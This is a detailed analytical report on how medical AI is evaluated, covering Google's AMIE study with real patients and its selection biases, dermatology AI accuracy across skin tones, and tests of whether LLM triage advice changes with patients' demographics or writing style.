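Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, recruited patients before their appointments and checked their records eight weeks later, whereas the Doctronic and K Health studies reviewed past visits. A prospective study like this can compare the AI's answer with the patient's eventual diagnosis. But it requires each patient's consent, and volunteers may be less representative of the clinic's patients than people drawn from consecutive visits would be.

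AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a medical chatbot built on Google's Gemini models. Google had previously tested it on actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with real patients at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients from April to November 2025. People who had booked an urgent-care appointment, in person or by telehealth, chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the complaint and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and could stop it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in The Lancet in October, according to Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet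 suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

### Who could take part

| Entry condition | Whom it probably leaves out |
|---|---|
| English as the primary language in the health record | People who mainly speak Spanish, Haitian Creole, Mandarin or another language |
| Enrolment in the clinic's online patient portal | People who rarely go online, many of them old |
| A device other than a mobile phone, such as a laptop | People whose phone is their only computer, many of them poor, and people with no device |
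| No known pregnancy | Pregnant women, whatever their complaint |
| No mental health complaint | People seeking help for depression, anxiety and similar problems |
| A single main complaint | People with several problems at once, who are more often old |
| An established patient of the clinic | New patients and people without a regular doctor |
| No need for emergency care, in the view of triage staff | The most acutely ill |

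Some of these conditions have little to do with AMIE. Patients needed laptops because the supervising physician watched their screens, and the hospital's ethics board required the study to exclude pregnant patients. A commercial version could run on a phone, so the study left out some people who could easily use that version.

The mental health exclusion probably matters little for this clinic, where only 2.5% of urgent-care diagnoses were for depression or anxiety, but a great deal for telehealth, whose users nationally are often psychotherapy patients. The exclusion was also hard to enforce. Two people reached the chat before it emerged that they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, not the reason the clinic had recorded for the visit. In ordinary use, such patients would reach the chatbot even if its developers had not tested it on them.

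Brodeur and colleagues introduce their work with the worldwide shortage of primary care doctors, but everyone in the study already had a primary care doctor. They also describe the study as including "all-comers", apparently because it covered both telehealth and office visits, but that term seems too broad for a study with eight entry conditions.

### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

| Stage | Number | Who dropped out before this stage |
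|---|---|---|
| Urgent-care visits scheduled during the study | 1,452 | |
| Eligible patients who agreed by telephone | 140 | Ineligible patients, patients the researchers did not reach and patients who declined, in unknown proportions |
| Signed the consent form and began the session | 114 | 20 who did not complete the form and 6 who did not appear |
| Finished the chat | 100 | 7 with technical problems or protocol deviations, 5 because the system failed, 2 because of the exclusions above |
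| Also attended the appointment | 98 | 1 who was outside Massachusetts and 1 who had recovered |

The 1,452 visits were all of the clinic's urgent-care visits, and Brodeur and colleagues did not treat all of them as eligible. A coordinator screened patients daily, sent information to the eligible ones through the portal and then telephoned them. The paper reports that about 10% of all urgent-care visits were enrolled, but this is not a participation rate, because it does not report how many patients were eligible or how many declined. The share who agreed would be one in seven if 1,000 patients were eligible and half if only 280 were.

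The difference matters because people who refuse to talk to a chatbot may also be the ones who would describe their symptoms to it poorly. Recruitment was so slow that the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50 halfway through, which suggests that many people were reluctant.

The 98 patients correspond to about 7% of the scheduled visits. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, the researchers analysed 45% of the visits they started with, and Doctronic's cohort was a nearly unbroken week of visits. The prospective study is the most selective of the three by this measure, but the patient population it draws from looks much more like that of ordinary primary care. More than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits were by people over 60, whereas half of the patients at K Health's national clinic were 34 or younger.

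### The participants beside the clinic's whole patient flow

Brodeur and colleagues compared their participants with all 1,452 visits on age, sex and the share who were White. Eight of the 98 participants did not complete the survey that asked for these details, but the published percentages include them in the total. The middle column below excludes them from the total.

| | All 98 participants | The 90 who completed the survey | All 1,452 visits |
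|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 68% | about 74% | 74% |
| White | 49% | about 53% | 52% |
| Age | 51% under 50 | about 56% under 50 | More than half over 60 |

The match on sex and the proportion of White people is even closer than the paper suggests. The age difference is large, although the different cut-offs make it hard to measure. At most 48 participants could have been over 60, but that count includes everyone aged 50 or over and everyone who did not give an age, so the real number must be well below it.

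A small part of the age gap may come from comparing a count of people with a count of visits. A patient who came in three times counts three times among the 1,452, and older patients probably come in more often. The rest could come from the device and portal rules or from older people declining to take part. The paper gives no ages for eligible patients who did not join, so readers cannot tell these two explanations apart.

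Brodeur and colleagues conclude that, apart from age, the participants largely matched the clinic's urgent-care patients, "suggesting generalizability". This argument is weak because there is no strong reason to think sex and race affect a text interview as much as age does. In K Health's 2023 study, the large gap in agreement between men and women disappeared once the researchers compared patients with the same diagnosis. Age is associated with much of what could make the interview harder. AMIE's supervisors noticed that older patients often needed long sessions because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complex histories.

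The match on the White share is also limited evidence that the participants were representative. They were 26% Black, 8% Hispanic and 5% Asian, but the paper doesn't give these figures for the clinic's other visits. The English-language rule could have excluded many Hispanic and Asian patients while barely changing the White share.

Google Research describes the participants in its summary as diverse in age, race, and health and technology literacy. The survey partly supports this. It found that 55% of participants were extremely confident about filling in medical forms without help, and 46% gave themselves the highest scores for using technology. Not all were chatbot enthusiasts, as 37% used one several times a week and 38% less than once a month or never. About a quarter had asked a chatbot about their own health. But there are no such figures for the clinic as a whole, and the entry conditions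 excluded people without a computer or a portal account, who probably have the most trouble with technology.

Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* warns that having to type out complex physical symptoms can disadvantage people with limited digital or health literacy. It presents a video version of AMIE as a remedy, but the researchers tested that version with actors, so the study adds no evidence about real patients who struggle to type.

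The study's appendix compares the two groups' diagnoses, which Gemini sorted into categories. This is a more direct check on case mix than comparing demographics.

| Type of diagnosis | Participants | All urgent-care visits |
|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory, eye, ear, nose and throat | 14.3% | 18.3% |
| Skin problems and bites | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Back and neck pain | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Joint pain and injury | 11.2% | 12.5% |
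| Abdominal and digestive symptoms | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Metabolic and hormonal disease | 0% | 6.4% |
| Rare or complex diagnoses | 8.2% | 20.5% |

Compared with the clinic's other patients, the participants had more back pain and skin problems, less than half the share of rare or complex diagnoses, and no recorded metabolic disease. This is roughly what one would expect from a younger and healthier group. However, the appendix's diagnosis counts add up to only 89 for the 98 participants. If the other nine all had rare or complex diagnoses, that share would be about 17%, close to the clinic's, so the shortage of complicated cases is plausible but not certain.

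### Accuracy, without results by patient group

Three physicians read each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 73 cases (75%) and ranked first in 55 (56%).

This is a better reference standard than the Doctronic study's, because later tests and specialists' notes could correct a clinician's first impression. But anchoring could still affect it. In 35 cases there was no test or specialist opinion, so the final diagnosis was the clinician's own judgement, and the clinic had sent that clinician AMIE's list before the appointment. Many clinicians may not have used the list. In 16 of the 60 visits with clinician surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read the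 transcript.

Brodeur and colleagues break accuracy down only by whether the clinician reached the diagnosis through a test, through a specialist or alone. They found no significant differences. They report no accuracy figures by age, sex, race, language or literacy, although they collected all of these in the survey.

The study was too small for such figures to support firm conclusions. For the 38 participants known to be 50 or over, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. For the roughly 25 Black participants, a result of 56% would have a margin of about 19 points. The raw counts would still be worth publishing because researchers could combine them with counts from later studies.

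The age imbalance alone would probably not change AMIE's reported accuracy much. People aged 50 or over made up 43% of the participants who gave their age. If they accounted for 65% of the clinic's urgent-care visits, and AMIE's accuracy were 10 points lower for them, correcting the age mix would lower overall accuracy by only about 2 points. The more serious problem is that the older volunteers may not be typical of older patients. A 75-year-old who owns a laptop, uses the portal and agrees to an extra appointment with a chatbot is probably easier for AMIE to interview than most 75-year-olds at the clinic, and giving the older volunteers more weight would not correct for this.

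Physicians also made a blinded comparison of AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians'. They rated the diagnoses as equally good in 67 cases, the clinician's as better in 18 and AMIE's as better in 13. The clinicians' treatment plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The comparison covered the same patients on both sides, but its result might not hold for other patients. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the health record, while AMIE had only the chat. Both advantages should matter more for patients with long and complicated histories, so the clinicians might do relatively better in a cohort that matched the clinic's usual mix of patients.

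The safety results have similar limits. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat. They corrected or added to what AMIE had told the patient in as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), an account of the Lancet version. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, or about 8% for patients aged 50 or over. Triage staff had already removed anyone who seemed to need emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

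### The trial with Included Health

Google's next study is a randomised trial with Included Health, an American virtual care company. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial will compare Google's AI with standard clinical practice in consenting participants recruited from across the country. It still needed ethics approval when it was announced, but Google has since written that the trial has launched.

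The announcement does not give the sample size, the eligibility criteria, the primary outcome or the languages the AI will work in. No results have been published yet. *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI*, a July 2026 article from the American Hospital Association, only describes the partnership.

Included Health says it serves "millions of people nationwide" with virtual and in-person care and help finding doctors. Many of its members probably have private insurance, often through an employer. Its website lists a study of commercially insured adults among its research, which suggests this but does not prove it. If so, a trial of its members would include few uninsured people and few people over 65, most of whom have Medicare.

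Nationwide recruitment would still be an improvement on a single clinic in Boston. Regions differ in their illnesses, healthcare and patients' backgrounds, and the trial could show whether the AI works equally well across them. But recruiting across the country does not guarantee a wide range of patients, because an insured office worker in Ohio may have more in common with one in Boston than with an uninsured neighbour.

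### What randomisation does and does not solve

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to either the AI or ordinary care. The two groups, called arms, should therefore be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in results too large to be chance can be attributed to the AI. But randomisation applies only to people who have already joined the trial. It doesn't affect who is a member of Included Health, who sees the invitation or who accepts it.

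To see how the two problems differ, suppose an AI interview helps doctors diagnose patients who type easily but misleads them about patients who don't.

| | Types easily | Types with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with ordinary care | 85% | 75% |
| Correct diagnoses with the AI | 91% | 71% |
| Effect of the AI | +6 points | −4 points |
| Share of the trial's participants | 90% | 10% |
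| Share of the target population | 60% | 40% |

If patients could choose whether to use the AI, and only those who type easily chose it, its users would get a correct diagnosis 91% of the time and everyone else 75%. The AI would appear to raise accuracy by 16 percentage points, mostly because its users were already easier to diagnose.

Randomisation removes this error. Each arm would contain 90% easy typists, and doctors would correctly diagnose 89% of patients in the AI arm and 84% in the other. That 5-point difference is correct for the people in the trial. In the target population, however, the AI would raise correct diagnoses only from 81% to 83%. In a population where fewer than 40% of people type easily, it would reduce correct diagnoses, and the trial's overall result would not show this.

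The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a completed trial in China in which researchers at two centres randomised 2,138 patients who were about to see a specialist. Some of them first answered questions from a chatbot called PreA. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for patients who did not use it. Because the patients were randomised, it is reasonable to credit PreA with the difference. But appointments at American clinics last much longer, and the trial does not show whether PreA would shorten them by one minute, by 29% or not at all.

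Randomisation would also deal with the anchoring problem in the earlier studies, because clinicians in the ordinary-care arm would not see the AI's suggestions. If independent reviewers assessed both arms in the same way, the trial could show whether access to the AI improves decisions.

The arms can also become unbalanced after the trial begins. In the Boston study, 12 of the 114 people who began a session dropped out because of technical failures or protocol deviations. If a trial excluded such people from the AI arm but kept similar people in the ordinary-care arm, the AI arm would have a larger share of patients who are good with computers. Trials usually guard against this by analysing everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished the chat. The result then also reflects what happens to patients who can't get the AI to work.

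A trial could also measure whether the AI helps some groups less than others, but it would need far more participants. Detecting a difference in effect between two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If one group makes up only a tenth of the participants, the trial needs about 11 times as many. Google could reduce that number by recruiting more older people, or more people who find typing hard, than would otherwise join.

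## Diagnosing skin conditions from photographs

In the studies described so far, the AI worked mainly from typed text, so a patient's skin colour could affect its answer only indirectly. In remote dermatology, the AI works from photographs, and skin colour changes how a condition looks in them. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. The rash of Lyme disease is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but on darker skin it may look brown, black, purple or off-white. Eczema looks red on lighter skin and purple on darker skin, where it often involves more dryness and thickening.

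In a study by Groh and colleagues, dermatologists who were shown photographs also gave the correct first diagnosis less often for dark skin than for light skin. The gap was 20 percentage points for Lyme disease and 18 points for eczema.

### Google's analysis by race and ethnicity

Google built a tool that takes photographs and a medical history and lists matching skin conditions. *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (Way, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports the main test of the tool. The cases came from a telemedicine dermatology service, according to Google's *Interpreting skin conditions with AI*. *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool* (Way, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the results by patients' self-reported race and ethnicity.

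The analysis covered 1,047 past cases and 120 skin conditions. The researchers enriched the sample, so some kinds of cases appeared more often than they would among the service's usual patients. Twenty primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners read the cases, and whether a clinician had the AI's help on a given case was randomized. The reference standard was the diagnosis of a panel of three dermatologists.

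On its own, the AI's first diagnosis agreed with the panel's in 63% of cases. Agreement was 67% for both Black and White patients. For the other three groups (Hispanic patients, Asian and Pacific Islander patients, and everyone else) it was between 59% and 62%.

| | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI | Gain in each racial or ethnic group | Spread without AI | Spread with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
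| Primary care physicians | 48% | 58% | 8 to 12 points | 5.3 points | 6.6 points |
| Nurse practitioners | 46% | 58% | 8 to 15 points | 5.2 points | 6.0 points |

Clinicians of both kinds agreed with the panel most often on Black patients' cases, with or without the AI, although the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. This is fairly good evidence against a large disadvantage for the Black patients in these cases. A more precise conclusion is difficult because the published abstract does not report the size of each group. If the five groups cover all the cases, Black and White patients together made up at most about three-fifths of them, since a larger share would have pulled the overall figure above 63%. Even within that limit, the number of Black patients could have been 50 or 300.

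The last two columns of the table show the performance spread, Way and colleagues' term for the result for the best-served group minus the result for the worst-served. The spread reduces the subgroup results to one number, but it is above zero even when the tool works equally well for everyone, because the best and worst results in any set of groups partly reflect chance. If the 1,047 cases fell into five equal groups and the AI's true agreement rate were 63% in each, chance alone would produce an average spread of nearly 8 points. The AI's actual spread was about 8 points, from 59% to 67%. Results vary more in small groups, so a single group of 30 patients could determine the spread for the whole study.

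Chance can also hide a real gap, so a spread of 8 points could reflect either equal performance or a moderate disadvantage for some group. The clinicians' spreads are harder to assess because many clinicians read each case, which averages out some of the random variation. Both spreads rose slightly with the AI's help, but the abstract gives no margin of error for either change.

The measure has other limitations. Merging two groups can lower it, and adding a group can raise it but never lower it. It does not show which group is worst served, and a tool that is right 30% of the time for every group has a perfect spread of zero. Some developers instead report accuracy for the worst-served group. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), for example, reports 41.4% for the worst-served skin type on one public set of images.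 A tool that does badly for every group will also have low worst-group accuracy, though chance results in a small group can distort this figure too.

### Race, ethnicity and skin tone

Race and ethnicity are social categories, and in most American studies patients report their own. They can be relevant to how common a disease is in a group, or how late people reach a doctor. But a camera records skin, and *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* points out that people of the same ethnic group can have a wide range of skin types. Hispanic patients in particular may have very light or very dark skin.

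Dermatology researchers mostly classify skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Type I burns easily and hardly tans, while type VI almost never burns. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scale was meant to capture sensitivity to sunlight and matches objective measurements of skin colour poorly. Researchers also assign types inconsistently. Some ask the patient, some use the medical record and some judge from the photograph, where the lighting and the camera also affect the colour. The newer Monk scale has ten shades to match by eye, so it doesn't depend on how skin burns. A colorimeter, which measures the light that skin reflects, is more objective, but patients at home don't have one.

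Vice reported in May 2021, in an article quoted by UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County), that Google's main study had too few patients with type V skin and none with type VI. The 67% for Black patients therefore does not cover the darkest skin, where rashes look least like the pale-skinned examples in many image collections.

Even a cohort with the right share of Black patients may contain hardly any examples of a particular disease on dark skin. Google had an average of about nine cases per condition. If one patient in eight had been Black, there would have been about one Black patient per condition, and not all of those patients would have had dark skin. Some diseases are also much rarer in people with dark skin, or take a different form. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) notes that melanomas of the palms,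 soles and nails make up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin. A cohort could match the racial makeup of the United States exactly and include none of these melanomas.

### Two studies built around skin tone

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) built Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of photographs balanced between light and dark skin. They searched ten years of Stanford records for Black patients who had undergone a skin biopsy. They then matched each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II), from a patient of the same sex and similar age and, where possible, with the same diagnosis. The first version had 207 photographs of dark skin and 208 of light skin, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy.

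Daneshjou and colleagues tested three algorithms that classify lesions as cancerous or harmless. The table gives each algorithm's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen cancerous lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Algorithm | AUC in its original test | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers detected, light skin | Cancers detected, dark skin |
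|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4% across all skin types | |

Case mix partly explains the steep fall in performance from the original tests. Doctors rarely biopsy an obviously harmless mole, so even the benign lesions in this set were ambiguous, and many of the diseases were uncommon. The low AUCs are therefore a poor guide to how these algorithms would perform on moles people photograph at home. The comparison between light and dark skin is more reliable because the two groups were matched. When only common diseases were included, the AUC gap disappeared for ModelDerm, but DeepDerm still detected 71% of cancers on light skin and 31% on dark skin.

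*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) found that further training on the new photographs closed the gap. Training methods designed to even out performance between groups did not close it when the training images lacked diversity. The paper also found that dermatologists were less accurate on dark skin. This is a problem for Google's analysis, in which dermatologists supplied the reference standard, so any mistakes they shared with the AI counted as agreement.

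Groh and colleagues tested doctors' use of such a tool in an online experiment that imitated remote dermatology. In it, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries made diagnoses from single photographs. The 364 images were spread almost evenly across skin types. Doctors gave up to three diagnoses, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, dermatologists included the right disease 38% of the time and primary care physicians 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin.

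The basic version of the AI was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate on every skin type. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care physicians. But they widened the primary care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by about five percentage points, while the dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may not know enough about disease on dark skin to judge which suggestions to rule out.

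An AI that is equally accurate for everyone can still help some patients more than others, and testing the AI alone would miss this. The effect would probably be a different size in an ordinary teledermatology service. Groh and colleagues chose the eight diseases partly because dermatologists expected skin tone to matter for them, and the doctors in their study had no patient history. Google's clinicians saw a much wider range of conditions, which may be one reason their gains were more even. Another may be that Google grouped patients by race, which would make any effect of skin tone harder to detect.

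### Newer models

General-purpose chatbots can now read photographs, but at least one large gap persists on skin cancer. In February and March 2026, Bhagwat and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all 656 images in the completed Stanford set. For each image, each model listed three diagnoses and scored 3 points if the first was right, 2 for the second, 1 for the third and 0 for none.

| Average score out of 3 | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
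|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, cancers | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, cancers | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT, benign lesions | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Gemini, benign lesions | 0.99 | 1.54 | 0.96 |

Gemini was clearly the better model overall, but it scored no better than ChatGPT for cancers on the darkest skin. Neither model did significantly worse for benign lesions on skin types V–VI than on types I–II. Stating the patient's skin type in the prompt did not significantly improve accuracy.

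The gap for cancers rests on 48 photographs of dark skin, but it is too large to be chance. Differences in case mix could explain some of it. When Stanford's researchers could not find the same diagnosis on light skin, they sometimes matched one type of skin cancer with another, and the cancers on dark skin may have been harder to diagnose. Bhagwat and colleagues did not identify which diagnoses caused the gap. Both models also raised the possibility of cancer in more than half of the benign cases, so patients with harmless lesions would get many false alarms.

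Frederickson and colleagues reached a different result with GPT-5.2. They used 460 lesions from another biopsy-confirmed collection, with 92 in each of five skin-tone groups. The model's top three diagnoses included the correct one for 70% of lesions in the darkest group and 66% in the lightest, with no steady decline in between. But these figures come from dermoscopy images, which clinicians take with a lit magnifier that few patients own. On the simpler question of whether a lesion was cancerous, GPT-5.2 was right only 56% of the time. About half the lesions were cancerous, so this accuracy is close to guessing and leaves little room for worse performance in any one group. The full collection of 5,240 lesions also had only six in its darkest skin-tone category, so the researchers had to merge it with the next one, which made the darkest group less dark than planned.

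Other recent results mostly show smaller gaps. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports that its dermatology model was 55% accurate for type III skin and 48% for type VI, but only 46% for type II. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) found a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, an older specialised model. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier studies of skin lesions and estimated that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. It also found that AI performed best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone images, the kind most relevant to telehealth.

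The best evidence against a general skin-tone problem comes from ordinary clinical cases. *Closing the AI generalization gap* (2024) used 2,500 cases that clinicians had sent to Stanford's dermatologists for advice. The abstract, on Google Research's *Rory Sayres* page, reports that demographic factors were not associated with errors by either the AI or dermatologists, but certain categories of skin condition were associated with the AI's errors. This is consistent with the findings on cancer, because a failure confined to a few rare diseases on dark skin would hardly show in a broad mix of complaints.

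The mix of conditions can matter more than skin tone for a model's reported accuracy. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on SCIN, a public collection of photographs from people who responded to web-search advertisements, and on 5,811 hospital consultations. Using images alone, GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its first three for 49% of the SCIN cases sampled but only 25% of the hospital cases. Severe conditions made up 44% of the hospital cases and just under 20% of the SCIN cases. When GPT-4.1 was also given the referring clinician's notes, the hospital figure rose to 39%.

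SCIN is closer to what an online clinic would receive than a biopsy collection is, but evaluations that use it do not always report results by skin tone. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) found that the best of three inexpensive models agreed with the consensus of two dermatologists about as often as a third dermatologist did (29.1% against 28.6%). Of the 78 cases, 18 (23%) came from people with type V or VI skin, and the paper gives no separate results for this small group.

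Dolphin and Knowles also first had to discard poor photographs. All three dermatologists considered the images good enough to diagnose in only 318 of the 716 cases they had reviewed. Dark skin is harder to photograph well in dim indoor light, so this step could plausibly remove more dark-skinned than light-skinned patients, but the paper reports skin types only for the final 78.

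## Changing the patient's details while keeping the symptoms the same

Most of the evaluations so far had too few patients from smaller groups to show whether the AI served them worse. Researchers can avoid this problem with language models, the text-based AI behind chatbots, because they can run the same case through a model any number of times. They can describe a patient as a White man, record the advice, then change the description to a Black woman and run the case again. The symptoms are identical, so case mix can't explain a difference in the advice.

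### One patient, described two ways

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. One case was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was very thirsty and nauseous. Blood tests showed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. Three physicians had judged from published guidelines that this patient should go to an emergency department.

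| Advice from ChatGPT Health | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the emergency department | 7 of 8 answers | 4 of 8 answers |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 1 of 8 answers | 4 of 8 answers |

The eight versions for each race also varied the patient's sex, whether a relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance.

If race made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one in the table more than a quarter of the time. A larger comparison covered about 112 answers for each race, judging by the published counts. In that comparison, the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 17.0% of answers for Black patients and 14.3% for White patients. The true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for White patients to 14 points higher.

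A language model can give different answers to exactly the same text, so a difference in advice between two versions of a case may be due to chance. A fair test therefore needs many cases and a measure of how often the advice changes when the patient's details stay the same.

### Labels for race, income, housing and sexuality

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the team gave each case 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. This works out to about six recommendations for each combination of model, case and background. They covered urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

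| Label added to the case | What the models recommended more often |
|---|---|
| Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ | Urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment |
| Some LGBTQIA+ groups | Mental health assessment, about six to seven times as often |
| High income | Advanced scans such as CT or MRI |
| Low income | No further testing |

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the study, adds that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

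Apart from the income result, the labels mostly led to more intervention rather than undertreatment. The extra intervention can still do harm, because invasive procedures carry risks and someone who came in with stomach pain may resent a psychiatric assessment.

The 1.7 million answers are also less evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same 1,000 emergency-medicine cases. Repeating a case reduces the random error within it but doesn't show how a model would respond to other illnesses. A model's advice may have much less room to vary for a sore throat on an urgent-care app.

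### Typing errors, tone and gender cues

Patients reveal something about themselves in how they write to a chatbot, even though they don't usually state their income. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine changes to patients' messages on GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a specialised medical model. The messages came from 61 synthetic cancer patients and 147 posts on a Reddit health forum (the paper elsewhere gives the total as 225). The study excluded cases in which gender mattered medically, such as ovarian cancer.

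Each model answered each message three times. Llama 3 then extracted the advice on three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource. The table shows how often the advice on managing at home changed, in percentage points above the rate of change when the researchers resubmitted the original message. The examples come from a patient with skin cancer who wrote, "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs".

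| Change | Example | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | Adds "Oh god" and "really" | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | Adds "I think" and "maybe" | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | "Female" becomes "Male" | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | "She" becomes "They" | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
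| Typing errors | "pastV feWw days" | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | Replace full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | Random gaps in the text | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | "i've developed a rash" | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | "I'VE DEVELOPED A RASH" | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Nearly all these increases were statistically significant, the main exception being the 1.0 for typing errors. If the first two columns count the same cases, as the paper's definitions suggest, typing errors mostly led the models to recommend more care, while lower-case text mostly led them to recommend less. The last column relies on clinicians' answers, which were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

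The changes also affected men and women differently. When the researchers added extra spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. A second experiment tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly based on medical exam questions, including some in which an AI played the patient in conversation. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on the change and the format.

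One reason for caution is that the typing errors are random letters, which look more like the result of a faulty keyboard than the mistakes of someone writing in a second language. Another is that Llama 3 made the gender and tone changes. The researchers checked its work, but their printed example of a message with gender removed has "Gender: male" for a patient who was originally female.

The results also looked rather different when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers. Swapping the patient's gender still changed the managing-at-home answers 8.5 percentage points more often than the listed baseline, but colourful language exceeded that baseline by only 1.5 points and typing errors by 0.8. These figures are hard to interpret because the baseline is 24% in the table but assumed to be zero in the text. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general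 brittleness, not as proof that a particular change reliably pushes advice in one direction.

### How often rewording changes the advice

Replacing "she" with "he" changes both the patient's gender and the wording of the question. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two changes. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answers 14.9% of the time. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed them 14.1% of the time, so it would be a mistake to attribute the 14.9% to gender.

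They then reanalysed part of *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a follow-up by Gourabathina and colleagues that made similar changes to patients' messages. The reanalysis compared each change with a rewording that altered about the same share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller of two Llama models. None of the gender changes had a detectable effect.

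Resubmitting the same text, as Gourabathina and colleagues did, was a much weaker check than rewording it. In Yang and colleagues' data, the change had a larger effect than resubmission in 14 of 24 combinations of model, question and change, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was no larger than that of rewording.

This criticism is strong, but it doesn't prove that gender and style have no effect. The reanalysis used only 100 cases, and rewording a medical message can slightly change its meaning, which would make a real effect harder to detect. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage with 9,346 paired cases, includes a narrower control that replaces a name such as Keisha with Aaliyah, another name common among Black women.

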